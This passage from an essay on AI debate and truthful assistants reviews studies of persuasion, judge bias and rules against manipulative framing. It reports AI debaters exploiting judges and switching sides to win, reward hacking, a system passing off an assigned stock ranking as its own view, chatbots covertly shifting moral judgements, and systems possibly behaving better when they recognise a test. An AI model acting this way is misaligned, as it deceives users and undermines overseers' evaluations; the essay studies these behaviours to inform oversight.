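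*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used scientific topics that few people know much about, such as whether scientists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about their topic. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the arguments in both studies.

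| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar scientific topics | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Having an opponent seems to have mattered most for judges whose first verdict was correct. In 140 sessions, a lone consultant argued against a correct first verdict, and the judge abandoned it in about half of them. Mainstream judges switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

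However, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates partly because they had engaged thoughtfully with the consultants, so the debate judges may have been better at the task, or just more practised. The sceptics' first verdicts were also almost as accurate as the mainstream judges', so their identity can't have misled them much on these claims, whereas the judge in the climate example is in a more difficult position.

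The improvement on scientific topics is also less impressive than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some might have improved just by guessing again. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics partly because they expected people's prior beliefs to be weaker there, and they didn't tell the debaters what the judges believed. The result is therefore better evidence that debate corrects ignorance than that it changes beliefs people hold out of loyalty.

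*Confirmation bias* is about people's trust in AI itself. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always. Half of them read the system's arguments for both possible answers to each question before discussing it with the system. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the system's own answer was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. So a judge who can look things up may still only confirm what she already expected.

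Deliberate tricks can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, unnecessary length or a logical fallacy. They did this equally often for the true and false accusations. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side.

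That supports the worry that a debater can win by rhetoric unrelated to the truth. But Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, and an opponent who could point out the fallacy or the padding might have reduced the effect. Tricks chosen to suit each judge might have increased it.

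Debaters may also change sides in response to a judge's beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four AI systems questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. After recording which answer each system normally gave, they described a judge whose character suggested the opposite view and let the system choose which answer to defend. The systems switched sides far more often than they did without the description.

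Left to themselves, people rarely adapt even their arguments, and *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) notes that this holds when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. The AI systems were told to convince the judge and win, so switching sides was a reasonable way to follow their instructions. A debater with an assigned side can't switch, but it might adapt its framing instead.

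None of these experiments isolates affirming framing. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because they thought it hard to manipulate through text alone. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) comes a little closer. It instructs one AI system to try to change another's view of a moral problem, using either information or moral reframing. But the listening system doesn't risk losing friends by changing its mind, and moral problems often have no agreed answer to score its verdict against.

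A direct test would use human judges and factual questions, with the judges' identity favouring the false answer on half the questions. Across trials, the true side, the false side, both sides or neither would use an affirming frame. If judges were more accurate when both sides used one than when neither did, that would be a good reason to permit affirmation. If they were more accurate only when the true side alone used one, permitting it would help little, because overseers can't restrict it to the true side without knowing which side that is.

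### Whether a debater trained to win can hold a reason

To apply Dowding's common-reason condition to an AI debater, we need some idea of what it would mean for a reason to move the system.

Carro and colleagues treated consistent answers as a sign of belief. They asked each system 300 questions, five times each, and then asked reworded versions. They discarded every question on which any of the four systems was inconsistent, which left 145. They describe this method as relatively weak. Other researchers look at whether a system keeps its position when someone argues against it. By that standard, a system that changes sides to suit a judge may have only shallow beliefs. But these systems had instructions similar to a barrister's, and a barrister who picks the case that is easier to win hasn't changed her mind.

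The systems were more persuasive when they defended the answer they normally gave. Their beliefs may have helped them to argue, but they may instead have won more often because the judge tended to share their opinions. The judge was also an AI system, and in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question it chose the same answer, whoever was defending it. When another AI system compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's usual answer as clearer and more relevant.

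A consistent answer also shows only what a system concludes, not why. To find its reasons, one could remove a piece of information and see whether the conclusion changes. If an AI system becomes less confident that humans are warming the planet when it can't use the count of research abstracts, the count moves the system in roughly Dowding's sense. If information about nuclear power makes no difference to its answer, the debater shouldn't present that information as a reason to believe the claim, but could still mention it to correct a mistake about what the claim implies.

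But debates with assigned sides break the common-reason condition. If both debaters are copies of one system, at least one has to defend an answer that the system would not give if simply asked. Rahman and colleagues even told debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". We don't expect barristers to believe in every client's innocence, but we do expect them not to mislead the court. A rule for debaters could likewise require each statement to be honest without requiring them to believe the conclusion.

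Klenk's test is more demanding, because a debater passes only if it would have dropped a method that didn't reveal reasons to the judge. Training that rewards only winning reinforces any method that wins, whether or not the method reveals reasons.

The evidence on such training is mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly) compared with a standard method of training on feedback from another AI system. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematics while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. A trained debater might therefore give good arguments most of the time and still be a manipulator by Klenk's standard.

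Klenk's test is easier to carry out on an AI system than on a person. Overseers can run the same debate many times before judges with different loyalties and compare the arguments. They can also tell the debater that a remark about nuclear power makes judges more agreeable but no more accurate, and see whether it keeps making the remark. A capable system might recognise the test and behave better than usual, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

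### Four rules for debaters

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. One of these rules could cover framing. It could allow any frame, forbid appeals to identity, require debaters to declare their frames, or have them write without knowing who the judge is. The table shows how each rule would treat the five messages.

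| Message | Free framing | No identity appeals | Declared framing | No knowledge of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Affirming | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed with an explanation | Allowed, but not tailored to her |
| Reworded | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed with an explanation | Allowed, but not tailored to her |
| Group-cue | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed with an explanation | Impossible to aim at her |
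| Selective | Allowed | Probably forbidden | The explanation would reveal the omission | Allowed, but the opponent may expose it |

Letting debaters frame claims freely requires no enforcement, but it helps the honest debater little against an equally skilled opponent, who can bring the judge back to 38%. If one debater is better at framing, it gains an advantage unrelated to the truth. Rahman and colleagues found that their debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or encourage empathy. This is only mildly reassuring, because those debaters were instructed to win but not specially trained to win debates.

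A ban on identity appeals would prevent the group cue, but it is unclear what would count as an appeal. The figure "97%" can provoke the judge's loyalties without mentioning them, and an accurate list of climate policies can soothe them. In the worked example, the ban also leaves the judge at 38%. Overseers could instead ask judges to disregard rhetoric, as Kenton and colleagues did when they instructed an AI judge to "Ignore persuasive language." But a human judge can't disregard rhetoric she doesn't notice, and only 30% of the judges in the detective study correctly identified the side with the rewritten arguments.

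Some evidence suggests that judges resist framing better when they notice it, which would favour declaring it. Judges who identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Warnings had little effect in the experiments on targeted advertisements, while disclosure made self-affirmation less effective.

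Declaring a frame could therefore weaken honest affirmation more than it weakens some dishonest tactics. If the declaration halved the affirming message's effect, the judge would end at 47% and the honest debater would still lose. An opponent whose case already suits the judge's identity would have nothing to declare.

Having debaters write without knowledge of the judge is easier to enforce, because overseers only have to withhold information. The systems that Carro and colleagues tested rarely changed sides when they had no description of the judge. Withholding it may not reduce the judges' accuracy much either. AI judges in the COVID-19 study were right 78.5% of the time when debaters knew their profiles and had instructions to use them, and 77.3% when debaters knew nothing about them. Rahman and colleagues present the personalised debates as better but report no statistical test of this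 small difference. An AI imitating a sceptic may also respond to tailored arguments differently from a real sceptic.

This rule seems the best of the four. An honest debater could still tell every judge that the possible responses to warming include nuclear power, private innovation and limits on emissions. That corrects a common mistake about what the science implies, and the debater doesn't need to know who is likely to make it. But the rule can fail, because a judge may reveal her loyalties in her questions, and a debater can guess what a typical judge believes. Overseers could reduce the first problem by rewording her questions before the debaters see them.

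Even if debaters know nothing about the judge, her identity may still pull her towards the wrong answer, so overseers may also need to change how judges work. One option is a panel, since a frame that pleases one member may irritate another. In the study on scientific topics, combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels help less if all their members share a bias. When most members of a panel of identical AI judges started with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error.

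An honest debater may also direct the judge's attention to the relevant evidence. In the detective study, judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive. The first group may have been better judges, but overseers could test whether having every judge list the evidence for each answer before giving a verdict improves accuracy. In the climate debate, a judge who did this would have to consider whether nuclear power was evidence for either answer.

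## Standards for truthful AI systems outside debate

Most people question AI systems outside debates, for example by asking an assistant whether human activity is warming the planet. The assistant can frame its answer in all the ways a debater can, but no opponent replies to it. The assistant may also know a great deal about the user, and it answers millions of other people.

### No opponent, a personal profile and millions of users

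Someone who asks an assistant a question usually expects a frank answer, so the selective message is rational manipulation here, even though it might not be in a debate. She can ask follow-up questions or look elsewhere, but has little reason to unless she suspects that something is missing.

An affirming frame is also more powerful when there is no opponent. In the worked example about debate, the opponent's reply could cancel the effect of the affirming message, but an assistant's user hears no such reply. This strengthens the case for affirmation when the assistant is right, but it also means that no opponent will expose the assistant's mistakes.

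Many assistants remember earlier conversations, which can reveal a user's values even if she never lists them. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) collected a month of conversations between 20 people and a chatbot, then had an AI system predict how each person would answer a 57-question survey of values. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, though the system overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or misdirect them.

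Knowing the user can also improve an answer. If she runs a small business, an assistant can explain what different climate policies would mean for it. But if the assistant mentions private innovation because of something she wrote about taxes three weeks earlier, she may not realise why. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call that hidden influence. And if the assistant's profile of her is wrong, it may affirm a stereotype rather than something she cares about.

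The number of users matters because people who rely on the same assistant don't make independent mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser independently gives a misleading answer one time in ten. On any question, about 100 people are misled, and the majority is almost always right. If all 1,000 consult one assistant with the same error rate, they are all misled together one time in ten. People with different loyalties would normally resist different errors, and their disagreement might expose a mistake. An assistant that affirms each user's loyalties weakens that protection.

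An assistant with millions of users could change what a group believes by telling its members what the group believes. If it told millions of free-enterprise supporters that people like them accept climate science, enough of them might come to accept it to make the statement true. They would still have no better evidence for climate science than before.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews many experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions. In one, 1,242 people answered trivia questions, and their beliefs about the correct answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 after they talked to another person. In some studies, personalization added about three percentage points, while in others it had little or no effect.

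*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiments in the review. They compared 19 models on 707 political issues and shifted the views of 76,977 people by about 12 points. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In political conversations, many confident but unreliable claims may be a bigger danger than a frame that suits the user's values.

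Tailoring had a larger effect in an experiment on financial advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the evidence could support any order. The researchers assigned the system one of the six possible rankings in rotation, and it presented this as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it also tied every reply to something about them, such as their job, age, income or values. It might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

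With this tailoring, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and they moved further towards the system's ranking. The system used about the same amount of evidence in both groups. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the system as any more correct, trustworthy or likeable. Adapting its style of speech to their personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

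This nearly isolates an affirming frame, because the evidence stayed the same while the system connected it to people's values. Wanting an investment to last is also a sensible basis for choosing a stock, which may help explain why tailoring mattered more here than in politics. But the system would have used the same preference to argue for any of the six rankings, so in Gorin's terms its influence did not track reasons.

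The practical effect is less certain, because tailoring made no clear difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The system also kept reminding everyone that the decision was theirs. Rahman, Cowan and Desai note that earlier research links such reminders to lower resistance, so even a promise to respect someone's autonomy can help persuade them.

Chatbots have also shifted moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had judged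 harshly and for strictness on acts they had judged leniently.

Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people it also pushed towards strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with the neutral chatbot. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. That is weak evidence, since someone can notice a chatbot arguing with them and still like it.

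In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from people's overall well-being. Each group's judgements shifted towards its chatbot's principle, and much of the shift remained two weeks later. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers without adopting the principle. But in a second experiment, the conversations also affected opinions about public policy.

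Both studies show that the researchers who wrote the instructions could choose which way people's judgements moved. A company that writes the instructions for a popular assistant might be able to do the same. Neither study shows that people reasoned worse, because the moral questions often had no agreed answer. Bengio and colleagues also caution that evidence that AI manipulation works on a large scale outside experiments is limited, partly because people who hear competing views may be harder to sway.

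### What developers and the law require

A rule against manipulation needs a definition of it, and researchers don't agree on one. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments to produce beliefs that the person authentically endorses. The affirming message is as hard to classify under this definition as under the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

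In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, meant to teach it how to think and not just what to do (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, 2026). Anthropic tells Claude never to try to create a false impression, even through technically true statements, deceptive framing or selective emphasis. Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. But it must not use self-interest to convince them that something is true, and it must not exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases.

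These rules would allow the affirming message if its purpose was to correct a mistake about what climate science implies, but not if it offered an attractive policy as a reason to believe the science. The group-cue message would break them because it exploits the judge's wish to belong. The rule on selective emphasis covers the selective message.

Anthropic accepts some choices of emphasis. In its example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

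The honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. If a campaigner asks Claude to write the group-cue message for someone else to send, Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm determine whether Claude should help.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda. The Model Spec counts hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints as steering, so it would rule out the selective message. The affirming message would fit easily into an answer about climate policy but would be harder to justify if the user had asked only what causes warming.

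The group-cue message looks more like steering, because the views of the user's group don't help answer her question. The Model Spec lets models write general political arguments but forbids them to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulative purposes. Writing group cues for a campaign aimed at free-enterprise supporters might break that rule, depending on what counts as manipulative. OpenAI lets developers and users override many of the document's guidelines, so a model's behaviour may also depend on who deployed it.

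Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft in September 2026 and has not yet used it in training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code's restrictions cover "harmful manipulation at scale". Neither the affirming nor the group-cue message would clearly fall under that restriction, since both support a true claim and the harm is uncertain. But a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), describes planned tests of 15 behaviours, including transparency and support for human autonomy. Some of these tests check whether a model avoids false reassurance. The group-cue message might fail one of them, because it assures the judge that she has company when she may not.

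Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, binding since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In its guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes prohibited manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

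The affirming message is almost certainly legal under Article 5. The group-cue message probably is too, even if a court considered it manipulative, because accepting a true claim about the climate is unlikely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also restricts systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not list loyalty to a political group.

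Written rules don't guarantee good behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other AI models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Companies have since released newer models, but the result suggests that a model's average score can mask weaknesses on the rules that matter most here.

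### Five candidate standards

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed an early standard for what AI systems may say. Under this standard, systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard doesn't depend on what a system believes or intends, which would be hard to establish. It also allows for some unavoidable mistakes, unlike a rule that every statement must be true.

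Either version would address the inaccurate claims that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and would stop an assistant from saying that most free-enterprise supporters accept climate science. But both permit the selective message, because every sentence in it is true. Evans and colleagues suggested that users could ask a truthful system whether an earlier answer was misleading, though this would help only those who thought to ask. Bengio and colleagues add that training models to give true answers can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

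Another possible standard would require an AI system to give every audience the same conclusion with the same confidence. The persuasive chatbot that Teng and colleagues used would fail because it chose its side based on what each person already thought. Auditors could check compliance fairly easily by asking an assistant the same question while posing as many different users. However, an assistant could pass while telling both free-enterprise supporters and egalitarians that people like them accept the science. The same wording could also leave listeners with different levels of confidence, since one user may take "97%" as information and another as an insult.

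A consistency rule can also be too strict when people ask for advice. A 25-year-old and a retired person may need different investments, so an assistant that recommended the same ones to both would serve at least one of them badly. The rule works better if it applies to facts and to general advice. For example, the assistant should tell both people the same thing about which investments suit a retired person.

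Requiring AI systems to be willing to disclose the frame would rule out the selective and group-cue messages. Anthropic uses a similar warning sign, close to Breakey's sunlight test. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out, it may be manipulating them.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure protects people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden aim. For some participants, the interface identified the system's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the system's aim than other participants' did. Warnings on personality-matched advertisements had much weaker effects, perhaps because they revealed the tailoring but no harmful aim. The interface's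 disclosures also made people think the AI system was less reliable and less ethical. Because everyone talked to a manipulative system, the experiment can't show whether similar disclosures would make people distrust an honest one.

A system can be open about its frame and still mislead people about its aim. The system that gave investment advice could have said, "I mentioned your job because you told me about it", and participants generally noticed the tailoring anyway. But it did not tell them that its ranking had nothing to do with its own assessment of the companies. A disclosure rule therefore has to cover the aim as well as the frame. Even then, a system's explanation of its own choices may be wrong, and few users may see an explanation they have to look for. In Smith and colleagues' test of an early version of their interface, the 12 participants rarely used a detailed panel of disclosures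 beside the conversation.

A ban on feigned values and membership is easier to apply to an AI system than to a person. An assistant doesn't run a business or belong to a church, so it would break the rule if it wrote, as Carl did, "as a fellow believer in free enterprise". It could still reason from conjecture by explaining what follows from a user's religion without professing it. Anthropic similarly lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without saying whether tarot works. The rule would need an exception for role play the user requests, and its main weakness is that it permits the group-cue message, which refers to the judge's values without describing the speaker's own.

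The most demanding standard would require a frame to improve people's judgement of both true and false claims, as measured by the sensitivity test. It would rule out mere flattery, even in support of a true claim. Developers could run this test before releasing a system, but Bengio and colleagues say researchers still have a limited understanding of whether AI systems are equally good at producing true and false beliefs.

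Improving someone's judgement doesn't justify every method of doing so. Suppose an assistant works out from months of private conversations that a man still longs for his late father's approval, and tells him that his father would have wanted him to look at the evidence carefully. He might judge every claim more accurately afterwards and still have good reason to resent what the assistant did. The standard is also hard to apply to moral questions or to a choice between equally good stocks, because there may be no correct answer to measure a person's judgement against.

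The table applies each standard to the five messages, assuming that the assistant gives other users the same conclusion with the same confidence.

| Message | Every statement true | Same conclusion and confidence | Willing to disclose frame and aim | No feigned values | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Basis for comparison |
| Affirming | Passes | Passes | Passes if it corrects a mistake | Passes | Untested |
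| Reworded | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Untested |
| Group-cue | Passes narrowly | Passes | Fails | Passes | Untested, but likely to fail |
| Selective | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Untested |

The rules on truth, consistency and feigned values allow all five messages, so they can't settle the dispute over affirming framing. They still prevent other abuses, and auditors can check them largely from transcripts. Disclosure distinguishes between the messages better, but it depends on an accurate account of why the assistant chose its words. Only experiments can show whether a frame improves judgement, and developers can't run one for every conversation.

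An assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by telling everyone about the same range of responses to global warming, like a debater that doesn't know who the judge is. If it uses what it knows about someone, it can say so in the answer: "You mentioned that you run a business, so I've included what each policy would mean for you." The user then knows why that information is there and can ask for the answer without it.
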